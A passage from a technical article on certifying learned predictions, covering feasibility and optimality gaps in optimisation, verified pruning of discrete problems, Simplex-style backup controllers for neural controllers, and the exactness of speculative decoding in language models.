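The negative values are possible because the solver for the nonconvex problems finds only local minima. The figure of −2,300% probably comes from problems where the solver's objective value was close to zero, which turns even a small difference into a large percentage. On the nonconvex problems with quadratic constraints, FSNet's objective values ranged from 19% below the solver's to 9% above.

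The large speedups come from solving problems in parallel on a graphics processor, while the conventional solver ran on a CPU. The one-at-a-time column is more relevant to an operator who needs a single answer immediately, and there FSNet was slower than the solver on the easiest problem type. The solver also worked to a much stricter tolerance. When Nguyen and Donti loosened that tolerance for the cone constraints, the solver's one-at-a-time total fell from 3,702 to 1,896 seconds, which cuts FSNet's speedup by about half, to roughly 9 times.

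FSNet's solutions violated the equality constraints by a total of about 0.0001 on an average problem and 0.0034 at worst. Networks trained only with a penalty for violations were off by 0.06 to 0.22 on average. Some of those networks appeared to beat the true optimum, because a solution that breaks a constraint can have a better objective value than any solution that satisfies them all.

An exact *projection*, which moves the prediction to the nearest feasible point, would also give feasible answers, but finding that point is itself a constrained optimisation problem. On the convex problems with linear constraints, projecting took about 113 times as long as FSNet in parallel and 3.6 times as long as solving the original problem.

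### Bounding the loss with a relaxed problem

The cost comparisons above require the solver's answer, which a user of FSNet would not have. The user can instead compare FSNet's cost with a lower bound on the optimal cost. To get this bound, the user *relaxes* the problem by dropping or loosening constraints until it is easy to solve. Every feasible answer to the original problem is also feasible in the relaxed one, so the relaxed minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum.

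Suppose customers need 10 units of power and every generator charges 10 per unit. The wires lose some power, so the generators must produce at least 10 units. Ignoring the grid altogether therefore gives a lower bound of 100 on the cost. If a candidate passes the feasibility check and produces 10.2 units to cover its losses, it costs 102. The optimum lies between 100 and 102, so the candidate costs at most 2% more than the optimum:

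excess over the optimum ≤ (102 − 100) / 100 = 2%

Like the duality gap, this *optimality gap* bounds how far the solution's objective value can exceed the optimum, whatever the network predicted. If the relaxed problem is convex, its dual variables can also certify the lower bound.

With a looser relaxation that gives a bound of only 80, the gap for the same candidate is 27.5%, even if the candidate is optimal. An operator who accepts only gaps below 5% would reject an optimal candidate, and the conventional solver could not find a better one. Proving a smaller gap requires finding a tighter relaxation or splitting the problem into parts and bounding each part separately.

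The candidate must also satisfy the constraints closely enough for its cost to be comparable with the lower bound. A candidate that delivers 0.3 units too little would cost 99, which is less than the lower bound, because it solves a problem with a smaller delivery requirement.

### Discarding parts of a discrete problem

Many planning problems consist of yes-or-no choices, such as which warehouses to open or which parcels to load. A large share are *NP-hard*, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Checking whether a proposed solution is feasible is usually still easy. But *CASP* proves that for several such problems, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs can certify the optimum of every instance unless coNP is contained in NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

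The method in *CASP*, whose name stands for Certificate-Augmented Solution Pruning, does not ask the model for a solution. The model instead proposes parts of the search space to discard, and a verifier tests each claim. The fallback is an *approximation algorithm*, which runs in polynomial time and always returns a feasible answer that costs at most α times the optimum. For example, α = 2 means at most twice the optimal cost. The full procedure is:

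1. The model proposes claims of the form "this part can go", each with the data needed to test it.
2. The verifier tests every claim and drops those that fail.
3. The system applies the remaining claims one after another, testing each again on the problem as it then stands.
4. If the reduced problem still has a feasible answer, a solver works on it until a time limit. If the solver finishes, the system returns its answer.
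5. Otherwise, the system runs the approximation algorithm on the original problem.

Some claims preserve an optimal solution. Others may remove all of them, but the verifier can still limit the damage. Let ρ be the largest factor by which the accepted claims together can raise the optimal cost, and let α_red be the approximation factor of the solver in step 4, which is 1 for an exact solver. If that solver finishes, its answer costs at most α_red times the reduced optimum, and therefore at most ρ × α_red times the true one. If the fallback runs, the answer costs at most α times the optimum. In either case,

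cost ≤ max(ρ × α_red, α) × optimal cost

The bound holds for every prediction, so it is a robustness bound in the sense used for algorithms with predictions, but on the quality of the answer instead of the running time. The factors of successive claims multiply, so five claims that can each raise the objective value by 10% give ρ = 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. If ρ × α_red exceeds α, the bound is worse than the fallback's own. The system can restore the factor α by also running the fallback and returning the answer with the lower objective value.

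The system has to test and apply the claims one at a time, because two claims can each be true separately but not together. Suppose two roads of equal length join two towns, and the task is to connect the towns with as little road as possible. The system can delete either road because the other remains, but deleting both would leave the towns unconnected. If it deletes one road and then retests the claim about the other, the verifier rejects that claim.

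### How the verifier limits the damage in set cover

The goal in set cover is to choose sets with the smallest total weight that together contain every element. The relaxed problem allows fractions of sets, as long as the fractions covering each element add up to at least 1. If each element belongs to at most f sets, at least one of those sets must have a fraction of 1/f or more. Keeping all sets with at least that fraction therefore covers every element. Their total weight is at most f times the relaxed minimum, and so at most f times the true minimum.

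The verifier accepts a claim against a set only if the set's fraction is below 1/f, so ρ = f. This guarantee can be very weak. In rail507, a railway planning benchmark, one element belongs to 7,753 sets, so f = 7,753 and the bound allows an answer with an objective value 7,753 times the optimum. In practice, the threshold test removed 99.5% of the sets, and the solver found an answer with a value of 176 instead of the optimal 174. Solving the relaxed problem took 11 seconds and the reduced problem 7.7 seconds, compared with 530 seconds for the full problem.

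The relaxed cost is also a lower bound on the optimal cost, so a user could compare the final answer with it to get an optimality gap for that answer. This gap can be far smaller than the general factor f, and is sometimes zero. In facility location, for example, the task is to choose which warehouses to open and which customers each one serves. If the relaxed solution opens every warehouse either fully or not at all, it is also optimal for the original problem. *CASP* reports that this happened on all 37 instances of one standard benchmark.

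### A knapsack with three items

The knapsack problem is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The relaxed problem allows fractions of items, and it gives an *upper* bound because this is a maximisation problem. The best relaxed packing takes items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the knapsack is full.

Take a knapsack with capacity 5 and these items:

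| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The model proposes packing A and B. The verifier adds up their weights and values to confirm that they fit and are worth 19. It can then test a claim that no better solution contains a particular item by forcing that item into the knapsack and computing the relaxed bound for the remaining space.

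Forcing C in leaves a capacity of 2, which A fills, so no packing with C is worth more than 3 + 10 = 13. That is less than 19, so no optimal solution contains C and the system can discard it. Forcing B in also leaves room for A, and the bound is 9 + 10 = 19. The bound must be strictly below the known value, so the verifier rejects the claim that B can be discarded. If it accepted ties, the system could discard B, and the best remaining packing, A and C, would be worth only 13.

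The same test can show that an item must be included. Without A, the best relaxed packing is B and two thirds of C, worth 11. Without B, it is A and C, worth 13. Both values are below 19, so every optimal solution contains A and B. This solves the problem and gives a proof that anyone can check.

A weaker proposal does no harm. If the model proposes only A, worth 10, the claim against C fails because 13 is more than 10, and C stays in the problem. But the verifier must check the actual packing. If it accepted an unsupported statement that a solution worth 25 exists, it would discard all three items.

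### Verified and unverified pruning on unfamiliar problems

The *CASP* experiment described in the first section, in which verification prevented infeasible set-cover answers, also covered knapsack problems. A classifier learned from problems in which the items' values had little or no relation to their weights, and it predicted which items belonged to no optimal solution. One system discarded every item the classifier marked, and the other discarded only the marked items that also passed the knapsack test above.

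On problems similar to the training data, unverified pruning missed the optimum on 83% of instances, though by less than 0.15%. On problems whose values closely followed or equalled the weights, it missed the optimum on 97.9% of instances and lost up to 26.2% of the value. Verified pruning found the optimum on all 48 instances.

It also discarded almost nothing. The verifier accepted 3.8% of the claims on one unfamiliar type and none on the other, where every item's value equals its weight. There, the relaxed bound with any item forced in is normally the full capacity, because fractions of the other items can fill the remaining space exactly. No packing can be worth more than the capacity, so the bound is never below the known value and the test cannot pass. The solver then has to work on the complete problem.

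The claim in the paper's abstract that verified deployment "loses nothing" is true for knapsack but not for set cover, where the verifier accepts claims that may raise the cost. The verified set cover answers were up to 0.071% worse than the optimum.

The model's contribution is less clear. The verifier's tests for set cover and knapsack are quick enough to run on every set or item, so no model is needed to select candidates. A prediction is more useful if it provides a good known solution, as in the three-item example, or if testing a claim is slow.

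A system can complete a predicted solution until it is feasible, run the approximation algorithm as well, and return the answer with the lower objective value, which is at most α times the optimum. This worst-case guarantee also does not depend on using the model to choose what to discard. *CASP* proves the guarantee and concludes that checking and the fallback provide the protection.

The paper also tests keeping only the predicted elements that have a high value in the solution to the relaxed problem. For *vertex cover*, the task of choosing vertices so that every edge has at least one chosen end, this lowered the average objective value from 1.32 to 1.03 times the optimum when half of the prediction's entries were wrong. But a method that used the relaxed solution without the prediction also reached about 1.03.

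### Fixing predicted variables without a check

Software often represents discrete problems as *mixed-integer linear programs*, which have linear costs and constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Most solvers use *branch and bound*. They split the problem in two, for example by setting a variable to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and compute a relaxed bound for each branch. The solver discards a branch if its bound shows that it cannot contain anything better than the best known solution. This applies the knapsack test to groups of solutions.

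Learned methods often shrink the problem without such a test. *Apollo-MILP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes *Neural Diving*, in which a network predicts values for the variables, the system fixes some variables at those values, and a solver finds the best values for the rest. If the fixed values are wrong, the reduced problem may contain only poor solutions or none. In the three-item knapsack, fixing C as packed lowers the best total value from 19 to 13. Fixing both B and C as packed leaves no feasible solution, because together they weigh 6.

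*Predict-and-Search* is more cautious because it lets the solver change a limited number of the predicted values. Suppose the network predicts A and C. The best packing is still worth 13 if the solver can change only one value, but changing two values lets it replace C with B and reach 19. A larger limit makes the method safer but leaves the solver with a larger search, and nobody knows in advance which limit is large enough.

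Apollo-MILP alternates between running a limited search around the prediction and fixing the variables for which the network is confident and the search result agrees with the prediction. Liu and colleagues report that this at least halved the solution gap compared with other learned methods. Confidence and agreement do not prove that a value belongs to an optimal solution, because the network and the limited search can both produce the same wrong value. Their description of the method as "preserving optimality" is therefore not a guarantee.

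A solver's proof of optimality for the reduced problem does not apply to the original problem. A user can get a guarantee for the original by solving its relaxed version. In the knapsack example, the relaxed optimum is 19, so an answer of 13 has at least 68% of the optimal value. If that is not enough, the system can release the fixed variables and continue solving the full problem, with the answer of 13 as the best known solution.

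### Warm starts that make integer solvers slower

Giving the solver a starting point instead of fixing variables avoids this loss, as long as the solver discards branches only for valid reasons. As with warm starts in earlier sections, the risk is a longer running time. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a large set of integer programs in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*. Their starting points came from earlier solves of similar problems, not from a learned model, so the results show how the solver responds to extra information but not how good a model's predictions would be.

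Solving each program determines whether small pixel changes can make a neural network misclassify an image. The researchers reused the search tree and other results from one solve when they ran the open-source solver SYMPHONY on a related problem, which had a different limit on the pixel changes, a different image or a different network.

With a warm start, most problems became much faster to solve. For one network, the mean time fell from 538 to 16 seconds when both the earlier and the new problem ended in a proof that no harmful change exists. Problems that had not finished within an hour often finished. But when both problems had a harmful change to find, the warm start slowed the solver on 116 of 120 problems, and the mean time rose from 142 to 731 seconds. When the new problem involved a different network, 54 of 133 problems became faster and 43 became slower.

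The share of slowdowns is uncertain. Bosman and colleagues conclude that 301 of 1,128 cases became slower, by 364% on average, but the counts in their results table add up to 212 of 2,455. The table excludes 69 runs that ended in an error. To limit slowdowns, a system could run the solver with and without the warm start in parallel and stop when either finishes, but this takes twice the computing power.

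A search tree from an earlier solve contains both solutions and bounds. The solver can check an old solution directly against the new constraints, but an old bound may no longer be true, and a solver that relies on a false bound can discard the optimum. Suppose item C in the knapsack is worth 10 today instead of 3. Packing A and C is now worth 20, while packing A and B is worth 19. If the solver reused yesterday's bound of 13 for packings with C, it would discard those packings and return A and B.

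Bosman and colleagues note that the old bounds stay valid if the new problem only tightens the limit on pixel changes, because every change it allows was already allowed. If the image or the network changes, the solver has to solve the relaxed problem again. A bound predicted by a learned model would need a check in every case, for example with dual values that prove the bound for the current problem.

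## Learned controllers with a safe backup controller

In the cases so far, a system could discard a bad prediction and lose only time. A controller's output is an action, such as pressing a car's accelerator, which the system cannot undo once the car has moved. The check therefore has to come before the action. It also has to cover more than the action's immediate result, because a car that has not hit anything yet may already be moving too fast to stop in time.

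The fallback is also weaker than the one assumed in the first section's general proof, which returns a correct output for every input. For example, braking can't stop an ordinary car in time if it is 10 m from a wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s. The checker therefore has to keep the system in states from which the fallback still works.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the standard arrangement, *Simplex*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts:

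- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, which today is often a neural network;
- a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified;
- a switching rule that decides which of the two controls the machine.

Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, written under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers call the general approach *runtime assurance*, and *GURU* (2026) cites work that applies it to aircraft and spacecraft. A drone also needs this kind of backup when its solver misses a deadline.

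Let f(s, a) be the state one time step after the machine takes action a in state s, and let b(s) be the action that the backup would take. The *recoverable set* R contains every state from which the backup, if it takes over at once and stays in control, keeps the system safe forever. It follows that

- no state in R is unsafe;
- if s is in R, then f(s, b(s)) is in R, because a backup that keeps the system safe from s onwards also keeps it safe from the next state onwards.

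The switching rule applies the learned controller's action a if f(s, a) is in R. Otherwise it applies b(s).

Suppose the system is in R at some step. If the rule permits the learned action, the next state is in R because the rule checks this before permitting the action. If the rule rejects the action, the backup acts, and the next state is in R by the second property. By induction, a system that starts in R stays in R at every step and never reaches an unsafe state.

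The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller and doesn't require the exact set R. If the rule tests for a smaller set inside R, every action it permits still leads into R, so the check is sound but incomplete. The check is unsound if the tested set contains any state outside R.

### A braking example

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s², which stops the car from speed v in v²/10 metres. The learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. The rule has to add the distance covered during that half second to the braking distance afterwards:

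distance while accelerating = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

speed afterwards = 20 + 2 × 0.5 = 21 m/s

braking distance = 21² / 10 = 44.1 m

The car needs 54.35 m in total. If the gap is 60 m, the rule permits the action. If the gap is 50 m, the rule rejects it and the backup brakes at once, which stops the car in 20²/10 = 40 m.

A rule that checked only for a collision within the next half second would permit the acceleration at 50 m from the obstacle, because the car would still be 39.75 m away afterwards. But even if the car then braked fully, it would hit the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s.

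Some systems use other signals to decide when to switch, such as the learned controller's uncertainty. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) hands a laboratory robot over to a backup when that uncertainty is too high. This raised the success rate in every experiment, but the backup occasionally could not reset a vial. The induction proof does not apply to this kind of switching because a network's uncertainty does not determine whether the backup can still recover.

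### A simulated rover that learns from its rejected actions

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) tested the approach on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. A neural network chose the rover's acceleration ten times a second. The backup controller braked the rover to a stop, turned it to a safe heading and drove it on slowly enough that it could stop again.

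The rover's 32 distance sensors measured the gap to the nearest obstacle. A state counted as recoverable if this gap was at least the braking distance plus 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for the blind spots between sensors. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, the braking distance was 0.2 m, so the rover needed a gap of at least 0.41 m. Before each action, the switching rule simulated one time step and checked whether the resulting state was recoverable.

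In early versions of Simplex, a rejected controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues return control to the network automatically once the gap reaches 0.81 m. Since this is well above 0.41 m, the two controllers do not keep switching.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. In those runs it was in control for a total of 70,974 time steps, or about 16 seconds per run. Meanwhile, the network kept proposing actions, which the rover did not carry out. The system simulated each proposed action and retrained the network, with a large penalty for any that led to an unrecoverable state. The table shows the network's results in 1,000 test runs without the backup, each of which ended at the first unrecoverable action.

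| Outcome | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

The obstacles stayed in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement could be smaller in a new environment. The guarantee does not depend on the improvement, because the rule checks a retrained network's actions in the same way.

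The penalty matters because a network may not learn from mistakes that a safeguard corrects. Phan and colleagues compared two ways of training a network to balance a pendulum. The first replaced each unrecoverable action in the training data with the backup's action, while the second kept the unrecoverable action and added a penalty. The networks trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, and those trained the second way did so in none.

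They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood sugar by injecting insulin. It cannot remove insulin after an overdose, so the backup can only turn off the pump. A state is recoverable if blood sugar will not fall below 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The guarantee therefore covers low blood sugar but not high blood sugar, which turning off the pump cannot correct. With a deliberately undertrained network, the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs. After they retrained the network on these runs, the backup never took over in the remaining 9,600.

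### Tests on real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran neural controllers on physical hardware. One of them balanced a pole at the end of a motor-driven arm. The researchers approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid in four variables, the angles of the arm and pole and their speeds. The system tracks how close it is to the edge of this set with a number that is 0 at the balance point and 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. The backup takes over at 1 and returns control to the network at 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup took over and recovered it.

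This system tests the current state instead of the state after the next action. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires looking one step ahead, because a single bad command could move the pole from inside the ellipsoid to a state the backup cannot recover from. They left out the lookahead because computing time was short, the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Their results are evidence that the system works, but the induction proof does not apply to it.

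The researchers also drove a rover along a 20 m corridor. The system limits the rover's speed as it approaches an obstacle and stops it if it gets too close. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 ms.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet, in September 2024. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The system repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and records the smallest safety margin along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

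command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero. The induction proof above does not cover mixed commands. The proof for this method instead relies on the backup having full control at the edge of the recoverable set, which keeps the aircraft inside the set.

The pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and did not leave its permitted airspace. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. The researchers counted all 14 test points as successes.

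Singletary and colleagues say they also demonstrate the method for AI-based flight controllers, but a human flew these tests. A pilot who tries to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a bad network, though a network's errors could differ from a pilot's. AI agents have since flown the same aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, but gives no figures on how often a safety system overrode the agent.

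### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The switching rule predicts f(s, a) with a model of the machine and its surroundings, so the proof holds only as far as the model is accurate. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². After accelerating, it would need 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop, for a total of 65.4 m. At a gap of 60 m, the rule would permit the action and the car would crash.

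One remedy is to check the worst case instead of the expected one. If the rule assumes braking of 4 m/s², the car is safe on every road that allows at least that much. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) did this for seven simulated robots in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They took about 2 ms to compute every position the robots could reach under bounded sensor errors or disturbances. Engineers still have to choose the bounds, and a disturbance that exceeds them can make the system unsafe.

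Sensors can also miss obstacles. Phan and colleagues assume that no obstacle extends more than 1 cm into the blind spot between two neighbouring sensors. This held for their obstacles, which had a radius of at least 25 cm, but a thin pole could violate it. Nesti and colleagues reduce the risk by giving the safety system only laser distance measurements, which need no learned model to interpret, while the neural controller's part also uses the camera. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, with the learned and safety parts working together. The guarantee still depends on some trusted sensor in both designs.

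Even with an accurate model, the guarantee covers only the safety conditions that the designers specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected faulty high-level commands into a driving system and found that vehicle-level safety checks alone did not keep the mission correct. For example, a car can avoid every collision and still drive to the wrong place. The paper proposes checking the high-level commands too.

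### When there are too many variables

For the car, a simple formula in speed and distance describes the recoverable set. Most machines have more variables, and the computation needed to find the exact set grows exponentially with the number of variables. A table with 100 values per variable has 10⁸ entries for the pole's four variables and 10³² for the 16 variables in a detailed F-16 model.

A simple set inside the recoverable set can replace it, as the ellipsoid does for the pole. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a single threshold on a predicted safety-critical value, set low enough that the backup can still respond with full authority. The paper's proof covers a linear approximation of the backup's behaviour, so it does not automatically extend to the real machine.

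The system can also simulate the backup from one particular state, as on the F-16, instead of computing a set. It only has to determine whether the backup works from that state.

Mehmood and colleagues remove the need for a verified backup controller. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action and a second untrusted program extends it into a complete plan. The plan must end in a situation that stays safe indefinitely, such as a parked car or aircraft flying away from one another. The checker simulates the plan, and if the plan is safe, the system stores it and carries out its first action. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the system continues with the previously stored plan.

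In the braking example with a 60 m gap, the plan is to accelerate for half a second and then brake to a stop. The checker accepts the plan because the car would stop within 54.35 m. If both programs crash after the first half second, the car has 49.75 m left and can follow the stored plan, which stops it in 44.1 m.

The safety proof is again by induction. If the system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with other safe plans, it always has one to follow. The proof makes no assumptions about either untrusted program.

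Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The planning program used neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart. With three aircraft and no checker, two of them came within 175 feet of each other, below the 500-foot limit for a near miss. With the checker, which required 1,500 feet of separation, the closest distance was 1,602 feet. With 15 aircraft and 240 variables, it was 1,500.5 feet.

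A margin of half a foot was enough only because the checker and the simulated world used the same model. Computing speed could also be a problem. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the system chose new actions every two seconds, so one processor could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for 15 aircraft between decisions. A real system would need faster code or more processors.

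### When the backup takes over too often

A cautious rule makes the backup controller take over when it doesn't need to. If the rule in the braking example assumes a wet road, it rejects the acceleration at a gap of 60 m even on a dry road, where the car would have stopped in time.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the learned controller always keeps control under three conditions: each of its actions leaves some safe plan available, the planning program finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real planners and checkers rarely meet these conditions exactly, but a more precise check can still reduce interventions. The collision-avoidance networks alone kept four aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The system with the checker let them come within 1,600 feet, so they could stay much closer to their direct routes.

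Retraining also helps, as it did for Phan and colleagues' rover. Another option is to blend the commands, which *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposed to avoid sudden switches. On the F-16, blending left the pilot with partial control throughout the altitude test. But the aircraft bounced gently while the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, and the system began to intervene relatively far above it. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the floor, but they chose to leave more with the pilot.

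Making the check less strict can also remove the guarantee. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's safety zones small at the sides, because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe because a limit inside the network kept its output to at most 1 m/s. But the network was untrusted, and their simulated attack raised the limit to 2 m/s. The rover still reached the end of the corridor, but the argument for the small side zones no longer applied.

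## Fast text generation checked by a larger language model

Unlike a controller, which cannot take back an action, a text generator can discard words before anyone reads them. *Speculative decoding* uses this to make a large language model write faster. A small *draft model* proposes the next few words, and the large *target model* determines which to keep. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) developed the method, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) developed it independently in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, describe it as standard in software for serving language models, such as vLLM and SGLang.

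The checker here, the target model, is itself a learned model. The first section ruled out language models as checkers because nobody can prove them sound. Speculative decoding avoids this problem because its text only has to follow the target model's own probabilities, which are correct by definition.

### Drafting, scoring and correcting

Language models generate text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. With a large model, most of each run is spent moving the model's weights from memory to the processor, so scoring five positions in one run takes about as long as scoring one. To score a position, the target model needs the tokens before it, and the draft supplies them.

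Let p(x) be the target model's probability for token x at some position and q(x) the draft model's. Each round works as follows:

1. The draft model writes γ tokens, one after another.
2. The target model runs once over the text and the draft. This gives p at each drafted position and at the position after the draft.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
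4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one more token from p.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only two tokens can follow. The target model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The software accepts a drafted Canberra with probability 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 and always accepts a drafted Sydney. After a rejection, the target probability minus the draft probability is −0.3 for Canberra and 0.3 for Sydney, so the replacement is always Sydney.

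| Token | Drafted and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sydney | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The totals match the target model, and the acceptance rate is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Drawing the replacement from p itself would give Canberra a total probability of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 instead of 0.6.

### Why the output has the target model's distribution

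A token x can enter the text in two ways. The draft model can propose it and the software accept it, which has probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Summing this over all tokens gives the acceptance rate. Since the values of p add up to 1, the probability of a rejection is

1 − Σ min(p, q) = Σ (p − min(p, q)) = Σ max(0, p − q)

The other way is as a replacement. The replacement is x with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)) divided by Σ max(0, p − q). That divisor equals the probability of a rejection, so the two cancel, and x enters as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding both ways gives

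min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

Each new token therefore has the distribution that the target model would give it after the same preceding text. Since this holds for every token, the whole text also has the target model's distribution.

The proof holds for any q, so a poor draft model affects only speed. But q must be the distribution from which the software drew the token. Suppose a faulty draft model always proposes Canberra but still gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The software accepts two thirds of these proposals, so it outputs Canberra with probability 0.667 instead of 0.6. To prevent this, a careful implementation takes only the probabilities from the draft model and draws the token itself.

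The guarantee covers the distribution of texts, so a single text can violate it only if the target model gives that text zero probability. With *greedy decoding*, where the model always takes its most probable token, the guarantee becomes a per-instance one. The software accepts a drafted token only if it is the target model's most probable token, and the output is exactly the text the target model would have generated alone.

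### How many tokens each pass produces

Assume that the software accepts each drafted token with the same probability α, independently of the others. A pass always produces one token. It produces a second if the first drafted token passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on. The expected number is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this is 3.36 tokens per pass of the target model.

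Drafting also takes time. If the draft model needs a fraction c of the target model's time for each token, a round takes 1 + γc times as long as a plain pass, so

speedup ≈ tokens per pass / (1 + γc)

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that took 14.1 ms per token. Their draft model took 1.8 ms, so c is about 0.13. At α = 0.8 the formula predicts a speedup of 2.2 for drafts of four tokens and 2.1 for drafts of eight, because later tokens are less likely to be accepted. They measured speedups of 1.9 to 2.0 on summaries and 2.5 on computer code, which contains more predictable sequences. If the software rejected every draft of four tokens, generation would take about 50% longer than without speculative decoding.

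Some stretches of text are much easier to predict than others, so acceptances are not independent. Suppose α is 1 in half of the passes and 0.6 in the rest. The average α is still 0.8, but the expected number of tokens per pass rises from 3.36 to 3.65. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that the number of accepted tokens in vLLM varied markedly between datasets, requests and even positions in the same output. An average α measured on one workload may therefore predict speed poorly on another.

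### Speeds in recent systems

Many recent systems replace the separate draft model with a small add-on that uses the target model's internal values. *AgentSpec* (2026) measured one of these, EAGLE-3, in vLLM with an eight-billion-parameter model that wrote code. When the server handled one request at a time, EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times as fast as plain decoding, and *SuffixDecoding*, which copies drafts from earlier text, was more than 1.9 times as fast. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) prepares drafts for several possible outcomes of a check while the target model is still running that check. It reports an average speedup of almost 5 times and a 30% advantage over the strongest speculative systems.

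Speculative decoding speeds up busy servers much less than tests on single requests suggest. In the *AgentSpec* test, it became slower than plain decoding once the server handled more than 32 requests together. Many simultaneous requests already keep the processor busy, so scoring extra positions adds noticeable time. With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the target model scores five positions for every 3.36 tokens it delivers, which takes 49% more arithmetic per token than plain decoding. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) accounts for this effect by estimating the number of simultaneous requests from the rate at which they arrive.

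### Agreement with a model that may be wrong

In the Canberra example, the draft model is more accurate than the target model and would name the wrong city only 10% of the time on its own. Speculative decoding accepts all of these errors and replaces a third of the draft model's correct answers with Sydney, so the combined system is wrong 40% of the time, the same as the target model.

The rule worked as designed, because it compares probabilities and doesn't check facts. If the target model would write a false sentence, an insult or faulty code, the rule lets it through unchanged. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Chinchilla's programs passed their tests 45.1% of the time with plain decoding and 47.0% with speculative decoding. The scores are close, as the proof predicts, and more than half of the programs failed either way. Catching those failures requires a different checker, such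 as the tests themselves. Open-ended text may require a learned judge of truth or quality, which has no proof of soundness.

### When rounding changes the text

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Chen and colleagues claim only that their method preserves the distribution "within hardware numerics". Most language models run in *bfloat16*, a number format with eight significant bits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when it scores five positions instead of one, which slightly changes the results. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, this difference can swap them, and every later token may change.

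*FACT* (2026) compared the tokens chosen with and without speculation after identical text. In bfloat16, they differed at 128 of 12,800 positions (1%), all of them near ties. In float32, a more precise format, they matched at all 52,224 positions tested. If disagreements were independent, a 1% rate would change about 72% of 128-token outputs.

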